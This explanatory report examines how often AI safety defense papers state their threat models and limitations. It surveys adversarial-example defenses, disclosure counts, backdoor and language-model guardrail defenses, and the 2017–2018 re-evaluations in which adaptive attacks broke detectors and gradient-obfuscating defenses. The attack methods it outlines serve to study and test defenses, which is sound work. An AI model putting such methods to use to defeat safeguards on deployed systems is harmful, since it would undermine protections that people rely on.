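# How often published AI safety defenses state their threat models and limitations

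## What a threat model and a limitations statement contain

In artificial intelligence (AI) safety and security research, a defense is a published method for protecting an AI system from misuse or attack. Examples include training image classifiers to withstand doctored pictures, screening requests to chatbots, removing dangerous knowledge from language models, stopping image generators from drawing certain subjects, and hiding traceable marks in machine-made text. None of these defenses works against every attacker. An attacker who can freely change a model's weights could overwrite the protection, so a claim that a defense works applies only to some attackers under some conditions.

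A threat model defines the attacker a defense is meant to withstand, in terms of the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities. A limitations statement describes where the method or the evidence may fail. A paper can contain either one without the other.

### The parts of a threat model

An image classifier is a program that gives a picture a label such as "cat" or "truck". Changes too small for a person to notice can make it give the wrong label, and researchers call a picture altered this way an adversarial example. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019) proposed a defense called TRADES in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*. TRADES trains the classifier to give similar outputs for a picture and for the most damaging slightly altered version that the training procedure can find. They tested it on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten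 classes. Their threat model is simple enough to state in full.

In some threat models, the attacker's goal is to cause any wrong label, while others define a narrower goal. For example, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) point out in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, a guide to testing defenses, that people who detect malware may care only about malicious programs that pass as harmless.

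The attacker's capabilities are limited to altering the picture before it reaches the classifier, without changing any pixel value by more than 0.031 on a scale from 0 to 1. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) note in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* that this is 8/256, or about eight of the 256 brightness levels in an ordinary digital image. The bound is a proxy for "too small to notice". It assumes, as Carlini and colleagues spell out, that so small a change cannot alter what the picture really shows. The attacker cannot alter the training photographs or the classifier's weights, which are the numbers that training adjusts.

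The last part of a threat model is what the attacker knows. A white-box attacker knows everything about the model, including its weights. A black-box attacker has less to work with, such as a limited number of queries or only the labels that the model returns. Authors use both terms inconsistently, so readers may not be able to tell from the term alone what the attacker knows. For instance, the white-box attacker of Athalye and colleagues knows the network and the defense but not the random choices that the defense makes while it runs.

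An attacker's knowledge of the model can greatly affect how well a defense works. One of the TRADES classifiers labeled 88.64% of unaltered test photographs correctly. Zhang and colleagues measured 49.14% accuracy against a white-box attack, in which the attacker has full access to the classifier. When the attacker instead prepared the altered pictures on a substitute network, without access to the defended one, accuracy was 70.14% with one substitute and 87.60% with another. All of these attacks could change each pixel by at most 0.031. A reader who knew only that limit could not tell whether to expect the classifier to fail on about half of the pictures or one in eight.

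### Secrecy and adaptive attacks

Auguste Kerckhoffs, a nineteenth-century Dutch cryptographer, held that a cipher should stay secure even if everything about it except the key is public. Carlini and colleagues apply this principle to machine learning, arguing that authors should assume the attacker knows how the defense works, even when the attacker has only black-box access to the model. Security engineers call the opposite practice security through obscurity.

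The principle still allows a secret if the defender can easily replace it after a leak and an attacker cannot extract it by querying the system. Fresh random numbers for each input meet both conditions. A fixed random vector added to every output fails the second, because anyone who compares actual outputs with expected ones can work it out.

If the attacker knows the defense, a fair test has to include adaptive attacks, which are designed with knowledge of the particular defense they target. Running well-known attacks with their default settings is a much weaker test, because their inventors tuned them against earlier systems, and a new defense may stop them for incidental reasons that a thoughtful attacker would get around. Carlini and colleagues consider an evaluation without adaptive attacks to be "of very limited utility". They object just as firmly to testing against a "zero-knowledge"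 attacker, who does not know that a defense exists. Two researchers in the field had once used that attacker to show that some defenses failed even against so weak an opponent. The two came to regret not making this purpose explicit, and the guide by Carlini and colleagues discourages citing their work as support for testing at that level.

### The claim and the test

It helps to write the claim down. Let f be the defended system, let P(f, a) be its performance against an attacker a (for a classifier, the share of pictures it still labels correctly), and let τ be a threshold. The claim of a defense paper then has the form

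P(f, a) ≥ τ for every attacker a in A.

A threat model describes the scope of a claim, which is the set A of attackers and conditions that the claim covers.

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, built a training method directly on a claim of this kind. They write S for the set of changes the attacker may make to a picture x with true label y, and L for the loss, a number that grows as the output of a model with weights θ gets worse. Training then looks for the weights that minimize

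E[ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ],

where E is the average over pictures. The maximum inside the brackets is the attacker's problem and the minimization outside it is the defender's. If the result is close to zero, no allowed change fools the model, whoever thinks of it. The authors contrast this with a defense against "specific known attacks".

No experiment can try every attacker in A, so researchers pick a smaller set T, run the attacks in it and report the worst result. Since T lies inside A, the measured robustness is an upper limit on the true worst-case robustness. Mądry and colleagues attacked one CIFAR-10 classifier in several ways, with the same bound on pixel changes each time. Its accuracy was 56.1% against a single-step attack, 50.0% against a stronger seven-step attack and 45.8% against a twenty-step attack. A paper that reported only the single-step result would have overstated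 this classifier's robustness by at least ten percentage points.

Zhang and colleagues gave more evidence that running their attack for longer would gain little. Their most robust CIFAR-10 classifier scored 84.92% on unaltered photographs, 56.61% under a twenty-step attack and 56.43% when the same attack ran for a thousand steps. This suggests that more steps would barely lower accuracy, but it doesn't show whether an attack of a different design would do better. Their results varied widely between attacks, and two others within the same bound left accuracy above 81%.

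Choosing T at random doesn't solve the problem either. Carlini and colleagues calculate that if a system fails once in a billion cases, a million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of catching a failure. A mathematical proof can cover all of A, and Carlini and colleagues prefer proofs where available. But such proofs generally hold only for a specific set of images, and the best unproven defenses of the time had much higher estimated robustness than the proven ones.

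The notation also separates three questions about a defense. The first is whether the paper states its assumptions, which define A. The second is how well it tests them, which depends on how well T represents A. The third is whether the claim holds, which depends on every attacker in A, including those nobody has thought of yet. A paper can state its assumptions precisely and test them badly, and its claim can still happen to be true.

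### Three kinds of break

The TRADES result can be read as a claim with τ at 56% and A as all white-box attackers who keep within 0.031. If someone later found an attack within that bound that cut accuracy to 40%, the paper's claim would be false. This would be a break inside scope, meaning a successful attack that the stated threat model allows. Fooling the model on a few more images would not be enough, because the claim already allows for errors on more than four in ten.

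Now suppose the attacker rotates the picture, or changes some pixels by 0.1, and accuracy collapses. This is a break outside scope, meaning a successful attack that the stated threat model excludes. The claim about the defense still holds, although the defense may be less useful than a hurried reader had supposed. Carlini and colleagues would not call this a break. In their example, a defense is claimed to be robust to changes of at most 1.5 under one measure of distance, and an attacker succeeds with small changes under another. They consider the finding important and useful research, but insist that it does not refute the original claim.

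A break without stated scope is a successful attack on a defense whose paper never stated which attackers it covered. Readers can't tell whether the attack disproves the paper's claim, because the claim's scope was never defined. A vague phrase such as "small perturbations" causes much the same problem, since attackers and defenders can disagree about whether a perturbation of 0.05 is small.

Attackers also have to keep to a defense's stated threat model. Athalye and colleagues observe that it is often easy to find imperceptible adversarial examples by ignoring the bound in a paper. They stayed within each paper's own bound and defeated six of nine recent defenses completely and one partially, so their results count against what those papers claimed.

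### Why a claim needs a scope

Carlini and colleagues turn this into a general argument. A scientific claim has to be falsifiable, meaning that some experiment could contradict it. Without a threat model, the claim that a classifier is robust is either unfalsifiable or trivially false. Researchers who never say which attackers they mean can answer any successful attack by replying that they did not have that attacker in mind. If the claim is instead taken to cover every attacker, it is false, because some attacker could always replace the picture or corrupt the weights. The guide also applies this argument to researchers who are not concerned with real attackers and study adversarial examples only to learn how a system behaves in the worst case, or how far machine vision still falls short of human vision.

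Mądry and colleagues noticed a case that shows stating a bound is not enough. An earlier paper had reported 70% accuracy against changes of up to 0.7 per pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1. An attacker who may change each pixel by more than 0.5 can turn any photograph into the same plain gray square, and no classifier can recover the label from that. The stated bound was too wide for the claim to be true, and the 70% reflected the weakness of the one attack the researchers had tried.

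*Unfalsifiability of security claims* (Herley, 2016) reaches a related conclusion about computer security in general. Observation can show that a system is insecure, but not that an arbitrary system is secure. It follows that a claim that a measure is sufficient for security is always open to correction, while a claim that it is necessary cannot be falsified. A defense paper claims sufficiency, but that claim can be corrected only if the paper fixes A beforehand.

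Authors can narrow a threat model until their claim is testable but worthless, most obviously by assuming an attacker who has never heard of the defense. Carlini and colleagues concede that even the standard pixel bounds are "highly limited" and do not match real-world threats well. They defend these bounds by arguing that a system that fails against tiny changes will almost certainly fail against more realistic attackers too. That seems right, but it supports using such bounds only to expose bad defenses, not to certify good ones. Their guide therefore asks authors to state and justify the bound they choose.

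### What a limitations statement adds

A threat model defines which attacks a claim covers. A limitations statement can concern anything inside or outside that scope. It can acknowledge that the defense was tested against only a few attacks or on only one set of photographs, that the method slows training, or that it reduces accuracy on ordinary pictures. For example, Mądry and colleagues write that their search does not rule out isolated, more damaging changes within the allowed set. This limitation falls within the scope of their claim, but readers could not have learned of it from even an exact description of the attacker.

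The TRADES paper has a threat model but no limitations section in its main text. A paper can also state limitations without a threat model. Suppose a team publishes a filter that cleans up pictures before they reach a classifier. The team admits that it used a single dataset and that the filter doubles the running time, but never says how much an attacker may alter a picture or whether the attacker knows about the filter. Readers learn something useful about the evidence but cannot tell whether a later attack refutes the paper. Omitting a threat model is harmless in other kinds of work. In the limitations section of *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a survey of twenty years of research, Tekeste, Al-Hussaeni and colleagues (2026) warn that studies of images and language largely shaped their classification of attacks. They don't need to name an attacker there, because a survey does not defend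 anything.

Headings are an imperfect guide to whether a paper states its threat model and limitations. Zhang and colleagues report that greater robustness lowers accuracy on ordinary images, and their whole paper is about this trade-off. But it has no limitations section, so a count of such sections would miss it.

### How the norm reached machine learning

Tekeste and colleagues trace the study of attacks on machine learning to work on evading spam filters around 2004 and 2005. They call it a misconception that the field began in 2014, the common view, when small changes to pictures were found to fool the best neural networks. Computer security researchers were involved early and brought their field's practices with them. In *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?*, a paper for a computer security symposium, Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2006) sorted attacks by whether they tamper with training,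 how specific their target is and what kind of harm they do. They assumed that the attacker knows the learning algorithm, "as a standard security practice". They also warned that if designers measure performance against one particular type of attack, adversaries will devise types that the evaluation did not represent.

A 2007 workshop at NIPS, a leading machine learning conference, brought the two communities together. Three years later, much the same Berkeley group published *The security of machine learning* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2010) in a machine learning journal. It defines a threat model as "a profile of attackers, describing motivation and capabilities". The paper does not yet treat an attacker's knowledge as a separate category, but includes it under capabilities. Where the group was unsure of an attacker's capabilities, it overestimated them, following common practice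 in security research. *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a paper by Huang, Joseph and colleagues that grew out of a 2010 workshop talk, later discussed what limits an adversary's capabilities in particular applications.

The three-part form was in print by 2013, when Biggio, Corona and colleagues set out the adversary's goal, knowledge and capability in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (open copy 2017). They wrote that it is "necessary to disclose one's assumptions" about what the adversary knows and can do. They compared an attacker with perfect knowledge to one with limited knowledge, and capped how far either could alter a sample. The 0.031 in later image papers is the same kind of cap.

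The full framework behind that paper appeared in a journal in April 2014, in *Security Evaluation of Pattern Classifiers under Attack* (Biggio, Fumera and Roli, 2017). It divides the attacker's knowledge into five items, from the training data to the classifier's feedback, so that researchers can state each one separately. According to the article, many researchers had already simulated attacks on their own systems, but mostly for one application, one classifier and one attack at a time, and they had discussed the attacker's knowledge only qualitatively.

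## Counts of how often papers disclose their assumptions

By 2014 researchers had a standard form for describing an attacker. Finding out how often defense papers use it requires checking many papers against the same questions. The result would be a disclosure rate, the share of papers in a defined sample that state a given assumption or limitation. No one appears to have published such a rate for threat models across AI safety defenses as a whole. Several teams have published related counts, but each covers something narrower or different.

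### How such a count is made

The disclosure rate for an assumption is S/N, where N is the number of sampled papers to which the assumption applies and S is the number of those papers that disclose it. For example, N could be the number of sampled defense papers that should state whether the attacker knows how the defense works, and S the number that do. Both numbers depend on the choices of the people counting.

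Researchers who count disclosures first choose which papers to read, usually by picking a few leading conferences and a range of years. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) covers all 88 papers on attacking or defending machine learning that appeared at four security conferences between 2019 and 2021. *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (Arp, Quiring and colleagues, 2020) covers 30 papers from ten years of the same conferences, selected as representative examples of topics such as malware detection. Counting every paper gives an exact figure for those conferences, while the accuracy of a percentage from selected papers depends on how representative the selection is. Neither sample includes work that appeared only as a preprint or a company report.

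The coding rules tell readers what to look for in each paper and which label to give it. These rules can measure disclosure directly. *Technical Report* (2018) sets out the FAIL scheme for comparing attacks, which records whether the threat model specifies a limit on each kind of attacker knowledge or power. One attack in that report gets a "yes" for knowledge of the algorithm because its inventors state that the attacker needs complete knowledge of the model. It gets an "irrelevant" for training data because it never uses the victim's training data. The separate "irrelevant" label is needed so that papers aren't counted as failing to disclose something they had no reason to mention.

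Such rules leave room for judgment, so at least two people should read each paper without seeing each other's answers. The share of papers on which they agree is a flattering measure, since two careless readers who both answer "yes" most of the time will often coincide. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e),

where p_o is the share of papers on which the readers agree and p_e is the share on which they would agree by chance. Suppose each reader finds a threat model in 70% of the papers, and the two agree on 80% of them. By chance they would agree on 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58%, so kappa is 0.22/0.42, or about 0.52. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Fleiss' kappa and Krippendorff's alpha extend the idea to larger groups of readers.

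Published scores vary. The reviewers working with Arp and colleagues reached an alpha of 0.832 before settling their disagreements, above the 0.8 that the team cites as the mark of reliable ratings. *Chasing Shadows* (Evertz, Risse and colleagues, 2025), a study of security research on large language models, reports a mean Fleiss' kappa of 0.55, close to the invented example above. Scores also depend on the question, and how a paper treats its attacker seems harder to judge than what kind of paper it is. *From Models to Services* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 120 studies of language models offered as online services. The first author coded all of them, and the second independently coded a random 30. They agreed most on whether a paper was an attack, a defense or a measurement (kappa 0.94) and least on whether it tested an adaptive attack (0.71).

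Some teams, including Arp et al. and Evertz et al., first decide whether a flaw is present and then label separately whether the paper discusses it. This distinction is fair to authors because some flaws are unavoidable. For example, a researcher who studies a commercial chatbot cannot check whether the test questions were in its training data, and can only say so in the paper.

Two labeling rules complicate reading these results as disclosure rates. Arp and colleagues mark a flaw as "not present" if the authors narrowed their claims to accommodate it. This removes the flaw from the count, so the disclosure does not raise the share of flaws discussed. Both teams also use the label "unclear from text" when a paper gives too little detail for a verdict. A study of flaws can set such papers aside, but a study of disclosure would count the missing detail as a finding.

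### Threat models in security papers

Arp and colleagues looked for ten common pitfalls. They mark one, "inappropriate threat model", when researchers build a security tool with machine learning without considering that an attacker may target the learning itself. For instance, a malware author might slip misleading examples into a detector's training data, or disguise a malicious program so that the detector passes it.

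Six researchers who had published on machine learning and security at these conferences reviewed the 30 papers. Two of them read each paper independently, then discussed it with a third present who could settle disputes. The reviewers gave authors the benefit of the doubt. They revised their definitions twice and rechecked every finished review each time. They found an inappropriate threat model at least partly present in more than half of the papers.

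This result is close to a measure of disclosure, but it combines two failures. The team recommends that researchers define a threat model precisely and also evaluate the system against it. A paper could get the label because it never mentioned attacks on the detector, or because it mentioned them but did little about them. The sample is also a poor match for safety defenses, because a malware detector uses AI to protect computers rather than protecting an AI system. Some of the 30 papers describe attacks, such as methods for using encrypted traffic to work out which websites a person visits.

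The team checked the reviewers' verdicts by writing to 135 authors across the 30 papers, and got 49 replies covering 13 papers. On average, these authors agreed with 63% of the findings and reported 2.77 flaws in their own work, whereas the reviewers had found at least three in every paper. Authors who disliked the findings may have been less likely to answer.

The sample of Apruzzese and colleagues fits better because all 88 papers concern attacks on machine learning or protection against them, though only 24 consider defenses. The team reports that most of these 24 assume by default that the attacker has perfect knowledge, while some assume limited knowledge. Such summaries are less informative than they seem because authors disagree on what the standard terms mean. The definitions below all come from papers on evasion attacks, in which the attacker feeds misleading inputs to a trained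 model.

| Paper quoted by Apruzzese and colleagues | Term | What the attacker knows about the model | What the attacker knows about the training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Co and colleagues | white-box | everything | everything |
| Shan and colleagues | white-box | structure and weights | nothing |
| Xiao and colleagues | white-box | structure and weights | not specified |
| Hui and colleagues | gray-box | almost everything | nothing |
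| Suya and colleagues | black-box | no direct access or knowledge of weights | may have similar data, or ready-made models for the same task |
| Co and colleagues | black-box | nothing | no substitute data either |

The gray-box attacker of Hui and colleagues is therefore much the same as the white-box attacker of Shan and colleagues. The two black-box attackers differ greatly, because an attacker with a substitute model can first use it to prepare misleading inputs, as in the TRADES experiments.

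The word "access" is similarly ambiguous. Shan and colleagues give their attacker direct access to the model without saying whether that means reading it or also changing it. Suya and colleagues write in a single sentence that their attacker has no access to the target model and has "API access" to it, meaning that the attacker can send it queries. Many papers say that a query returns "a probability" to the attacker, but not whether that is one score or a score for every possible label. It can also be unclear whether the "box" is the model alone or the whole product. A deployed product usually wraps a model in other software that prepares inputs and acts on outputs, so an attacker who knows the model completely may still know little about the product.

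Apruzzese and colleagues illustrate these conflicts with examples but do not count how many of the 88 papers have them. Their examples show that a count based on the term "white-box" would be misleading. It would credit Co, Shan and Xiao with stating the attacker's knowledge, although only Co and Shan say what the attacker knows about the training data.

### How often authors discuss their own flaws

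Evertz and colleagues applied the method of Arp and colleagues to papers on language models. They screened more than 1,000 papers from four security and four software engineering conferences, held from January 2023 to December 2024, and selected 72. About half of these concern the security or safety of language models, and the rest use language models for tasks such as finding bugs in code. Fifteen researchers reviewed the papers, with two assigned to each, and neither could see the other's first verdict. They checked each paper for nine possible flaws, making 648 decisions in total, and referred 25 of those to a larger group.

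Every paper had at least one of the nine flaws. The papers discussed 15.7% of the flaws that were present or probably present. Arp and colleagues found a rate of 22% for a different list of flaws and mostly older methods.

Disclosure rates varied widely by flaw. Papers discussed the problem in 60% of cases where researchers let a language model label their data without checking the labels, and in 21% of cases where test material might have been in the training data. No paper discussed model ambiguity, the failure to identify the exact version of the model used, although it was fully or partly present in 62 of the 72 papers.

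The zero for model ambiguity needs careful interpretation, because an author who noticed that the model version was missing would normally add it rather than write a paragraph admitting the omission. This flaw is so common that it lowers the average considerably. The counts for the individual flaws imply that the share discussed would be about 21% without it, so the apparent gap between the two studies may come largely from the choice of flaws.

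Two of the nine flaws concern the scope of a claim, which includes the conditions it holds under as well as the attackers it covers. None of the nine is a missing threat model. One of the two is model ambiguity, such as reporting a robustness figure for "GPT-3.5 Turbo" without specifying the version. Evertz and colleagues ran the same attacks on two versions of that OpenAI model, and the attacks succeeded 4.6% of the time on one and 16.1% on the other, so a change of version can more than triple the success rate. The other is what the team calls the surrogate fallacy, where authors test certain models and then make claims about larger models or whole families that they did not test. The reviewers found it at least partly present or likely in 34 papers, and the authors had discussed it in five.

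### Attackers who know the defense

The largest of the four main studies covers only defenses against backdoors. A backdoor is a hidden behavior that an attacker plants in a model during training and later sets off with a trigger, such as a small patch in the corner of a picture. For *SoK* ("systematization of knowledge", a common label for review papers in security), Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025) coded 183 papers on these defenses from 2018 to 2025. All but two came from nine leading conferences, four in security and five in AI. The other two describe older defenses that later papers often use for comparison.

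For each paper, they recorded the attacks tested, whether any were adaptive, and what the attacker was assumed to know about the defense. They also noted what the defender needs, such as clean training data or access to the model's weights. They describe reading the papers manually and sharing the results in a public spreadsheet, but mention no second reader or agreement score.

About 58% of the defenses "consider an adaptive attacker", with around 55% at AI conferences and 67% at security conferences. It is unclear how much a paper had to do to qualify. Yet according to the same study's introduction, researchers "almost never" test a defense against someone who knows how it works. Both could be true if many papers discuss such an attacker without running the attack, but the spreadsheet field is about whether authors tested against one. For now, it seems safest to treat 58% as an upper estimate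 of the share of papers that tested their defense against an adaptive attacker.

Security researchers have assumed a knowledgeable attacker since the early work on spam filters, so their conferences might demand more of a defense. That could explain the gap between the two kinds of conference, but so could chance. Abad and colleagues list 133 papers from AI conferences and 48 from security conferences, which is enough to estimate the uncertainty. The following calculation is this report's own.

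Write p₁ = 0.67 and n₁ = 48 for the security conferences, and p₂ = 0.55 and n₂ = 133 for the AI conferences. An approximate 95% interval for the difference between two shares is

(p₁ − p₂) ± 1.96 × √[ p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂ ].

The standard error of the difference is √(0.0046 + 0.0019), or about 0.080. Multiplying by 1.96 gives 0.16, so the 95% interval is 0.12 ± 0.16, or from about −4 to 28 percentage points. The data are consistent with security conferences being far ahead on this measure or AI conferences being slightly ahead. Most of the uncertainty comes from the small number of security papers.

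The interval treats the papers as a random draw from a larger body of similar work, so it matters only for conclusions that go beyond these papers, such as the claim that security conferences in general get authors to think harder about attackers. Even for that purpose it is too narrow, because it ignores coding errors. If the coders had judged five of the 48 security papers differently, all in the same direction, the 12-point gap would have nearly vanished or nearly doubled.

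The 120 studies covered by Zhou and colleagues include 20 defenses meant to keep a language model's behavior within its rules, for example by making it refuse harmful requests. Five of the 20 papers report a full adaptive evaluation, seven a partial one and eight none. The share that tested an adaptive attacker is therefore 25% if only full evaluations count and 60% if partial ones count too. The 60% figure is close to the 58% for backdoor defenses, which would fit a generous reading of "consider" in the backdoor count. The similarity could easily be a coincidence, though, since the fields differ and 20 papers is a small sample. Zhou and colleagues also chose these defenses as representative examples and did not try to collect every one.

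*Decoding FL Defenses* (Khan, Shejwalkar and colleagues, 2025) examines the quality of tests in 50 papers on defenses for federated learning. In federated learning, many devices train a shared model by sending in updates without pooling their data, so a malicious participant can try to corrupt the model. About 40% of the papers used simplistic attacks, and about 30% ran their experiments only on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits that the team considers naturally robust. Such tests provide little evidence that a defense would stop an attacker, even when the paper describes that attacker fully.

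### Why none of these figures is a disclosure rate

None of these studies measures how often safety defenses state their threat models, which would require checking each paper in a sample of defenses. Arp and colleagues mostly read other kinds of papers, and Evertz and colleagues did not look for missing threat models. Apruzzese and colleagues reviewed 24 defense papers but did not report how many had incomplete threat model definitions. The figures on adaptive attackers do come from defense papers, but they measure a different property.

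The share of backdoor papers that state a threat model could be higher or lower than the 58%. Suppose one paper states that it assumes an attacker who doesn't know about the defense, and reports tests only against such attackers. It has disclosed a weak assumption, but a count of adaptive tests would record a failure. Now suppose another paper reports an adaptive attack but never says how much of the training data the attacker may corrupt. It passes the count although an essential part of its threat model is missing.

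Coding can even hide omissions. Zhou and colleagues sort attackers into six classes, such as users who can only send queries and outsiders who plant text in web pages. They assign at least one class to every study so they can compare papers that describe attackers differently. As a result, each of the 50 defenses they cover has an attacker in the final table, whether the paper named one or the coders had to infer it.

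Averaging the figures would not help, because they measure different things in different sets of papers. Counts of the attack and defense papers in reviews, such as those in *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research* (2026), do not show what the papers disclose.

*A critique of the DeepSec Platform for Security Analysis* (2019) comes closest to directly answering how often defenses state their threat models, remarking that "the majority of the defenses studied contain explicit threat models". It gives no number, and the sample is just the defenses that DeepSec's developers had included in their software platform, which runs many attacks against many defenses of image classifiers. The remark is part of a complaint that the developers ignored those threat models. One defense was designed to withstand changes of less than 0.031 per pixel, but they tested it against attacks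 that measure the size of a change in other ways. Any successful attacks would have been outside the defense's threat model, and the critique objects that readers could not tell.

A review of research on adversarial examples, also titled *SoK* (2024), is less favorable. It describes the attacker's knowledge as "overlooked and neglected by both attack and defense works", but this too is an opinion without a count. The two judgments are compatible, because a paper can state exactly how far the attacker may alter a picture and say nothing precise about what the attacker knows. Recording only whether a paper has a threat model would miss this. A useful count would have separate entries for the attacker's goal, knowledge and capabilities, much as the FAIL scheme separates kinds of knowledge and power. It would also record separately whether the paper tested each assumption.

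### Acknowledged limitations in medicine

Counts of limitations statements in medical papers give a rough idea of what a disclosure rate might look like. In *All That Glitters Isn't Gold*, ter Riet, Chesley and colleagues (2013) took the first ten eligible studies published in 2007 in each of 30 journals. Two reviewers independently read each of the 300 papers. The researchers had expected about 30% of the papers to mention a limitation, but 73% did (95% interval 68% to 78%), and those papers mentioned a median of three. Papers in general medical journals were more likely to acknowledge limitations than those in specialty journals, while a journal's rank made no clear difference.

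The medical figure of 73% is a share of papers, while the 22% and 15.7% from computer security are shares of flaws, so the gap between them doesn't show that doctors are several times as candid. Suppose 30 papers have four flaws each and disclose 26 of the 120, or 22%. The share of papers that disclose at least one flaw could be as low as 23%, if the 26 are all in seven papers, or as high as 87%, if each is in a different paper. The medical figure also counts a paper that discloses a trivial weakness but omits a fatal one.

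Medical counts show how much such rates depend on method. *Automatic categorization of self-acknowledged limitations in randomized controlled trial publications* (Lan, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) lists three estimates of how often biomedical papers report limitations: 17%, 70% and 73%. The 17% came from John Ioannidis's automated search of 400 papers, which ter Riet and colleagues think missed many acknowledgments. Lan and colleagues also tried to sort limitations by type, such as a small sample or an unsuitable group of patients. Five people labeled the same 50 trial reports, and the team found good agreement difficult to reach. According to *Frequency of limitations statements in original research articles*, a protocol for another count, it is hard even to check whether a paper states any limitations, because authors can discuss them in so many ways.

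The counts differ most on external validity, meaning whether results would hold for other patients and settings, which is the closest medical counterpart to the scope of a defense. *Hasty generalizations and generics in medical research* reviewed 533 recent clinical studies from four leading journals, and its figures by journal add up to 335 studies (63%) that reported limits on external validity. *Large Language Model Analysis of Reporting Quality of Randomized Clinical Trial Articles* (Srinivasan, Berkowitz and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to check 21,041 trial reports against a standard list of items such reports should contain. The model classified only 1.6% of them as discussing external validity.

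Some of that difference must be real, because the larger sample goes back to 1966, and the share of all listed items that reports contained rose from 27% to 57% over that period. But a fortyfold difference probably owes more to how the human or machine coders interpreted the item. When human reviewers checked the model's work on 70 articles, they judged 81% of its assessments fully correct, but its errors on a particular item could still be large. A language model could count threat models quickly and cheaply, but its work would need the same kind of checking, item by item.

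In medicine, 84% of the 219 papers in which ter Riet and colleagues found a limitation did not temper their conclusions because of it. Studies with industry support acknowledged 0.65 fewer limitations per paper than others, after adjustment for differences such as study design and journal. Puhan, Akl and colleagues (2012), in *Discussing study limitations in reports of biomedical studies*, suggest that many authors weigh "utter honesty" against the risk that no journal will take the paper. If so, authors have a reason to put limitations where they least weaken the main claim. Only 5% of the 300 papers that ter Riet and colleagues examined mentioned a limitation in the abstract.

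## Adversarial example defenses and the attacker who adapts

Disclosure counts don't measure whether the defenses worked. In three studies from 2017, 2018 and 2020, researchers tested whether defenses for image classifiers worked. Each time, they took a group of recent defenses, obtained or rebuilt the code, and ran adaptive attacks. Nicholas Carlini worked on all three studies, so they share a method and a point of view. All three teams released their attack code, so others can check the results.

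### Ten detectors in 2017

By 2017 researchers had mostly failed to build classifiers that label adversarial examples correctly, and some tried to detect the examples instead. A detector inspects each picture and rejects it if it looks doctored. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (Carlini and Wagner, 2017) examined the ten methods described in the first seven papers to propose such detectors.

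They tested the methods against up to three attackers. The first, the zero-knowledge attacker, is unaware of the detector. The second knows everything about it, including its weights. The third knows what kind of detector it is and how the defender trained it, but has neither the trained detector nor the exact training data. They mainly measured distance, the average amount an attacker has to change a picture to get it past the detector with the wrong label. A good detector should increase that distance a lot.

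Six of the ten methods were much less effective than their authors believed, even against the first attacker, who makes no effort to evade them. Some of the papers had relied on two older, weaker attacks. One detector caught 99% of the pictures that simple attacks produced. Against a stronger attack, the best version Carlini and Wagner could train caught 81% and wrongly rejected 28% of ordinary pictures.

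None of the ten defenses withstood an attacker who knew about them. Five added no robustness, three added a little, and two helped only on simple images. One detector for handwritten digits caught 98.5% of the pictures made by an attacker unaware of it. An attacker who knew about it succeeded every time, and the average change needed rose only about 10%, from 2.05 to 2.26. An attacker who knew about the detector but not the weights still succeeded 98% of the time.

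The most robust detector ran the classifier many times with random parts switched off and rejected pictures on which the answers varied. It still caught 60% of the altered pictures from the first attack that Carlini and Wagner tailored to it, but a better-designed attack succeeded 98% of the time. On color photographs, the attacker needed changes about five times as large as before, though people still could not see them. If the detector's developers had run only the first attack, they could have reported an adaptive test and still overestimated the detector's robustness.

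It is hard to say how many of these failures were breaks inside scope. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, find many detection papers unclear about whether a defense must anticipate new attacks or only catch existing ones. A detector trained on existing attacks may catch those well, as the 98.5% suggests. They think clearer rules might have avoided some of the cycle of published defenses and refutations. Most of the 2017 results therefore seem closest to breaks without stated scope. Failures against an attacker who isn't trying to evade detection are harder to excuse, because almost any reasonable scope would include that attacker.

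Some authors limited their claims. They claimed nothing about color photographs for two of the digit detectors, so those detectors' poor results on CIFAR-10 don't refute the claims. Another method worked on digits only because the border pixels of those images are nearly always exactly zero, which makes any change there stand out. On CIFAR-10, the difference between ordinary and altered images disappeared.

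The code for seven of the ten methods was not released, even on request, so Carlini and Wagner had to rebuild those detectors for the re-evaluation and may not have matched the originals exactly.

### Nine conference papers in 2018

Athalye and colleagues gave themselves less choice of targets. They took every defense accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine learning conference, that claimed to withstand a white-box attacker and did not rest on a mathematical proof. These criteria excluded two defenses with proofs and one that claimed only black-box security, leaving nine.

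These papers did specify a knowledgeable attacker, but most of their claims were still false. The seven defenses that failed fully or partly did so against attacks within their stated threat models, and for the same reason. Most attacks on classifiers follow the gradient, which indicates how to change each pixel to increase the classifier's error fastest. The seven defenses left standard attacks without a usable gradient, for instance by processing pictures in a discontinuous or random way. Some pictures within the bound still fooled the classifier, but the attacks in the papers could not find them. The papers took the failure of those attacks as evidence that no such pictures existed.

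Two papers considered a stronger attack and dismissed it. One, whose defense resized and padded each picture at random, reported 32.8% accuracy under the strongest attack it tested and described an attack over many more random choices as computationally impossible. Athalye and colleagues ran such an attack, and accuracy fell to zero. PixelDefend, which uses an image-generating model to clean up pictures before classification, dismissed an attack on the whole system as too hard to compute. Athalye and colleagues reduced its accuracy from 46% to 9%. Both dismissals assume a limit on the attacker's computing power, which Athalye and colleagues consider a poor basis for a threat model. They argue that a defense that takes ten seconds to attack is no more robust than one that takes one second.

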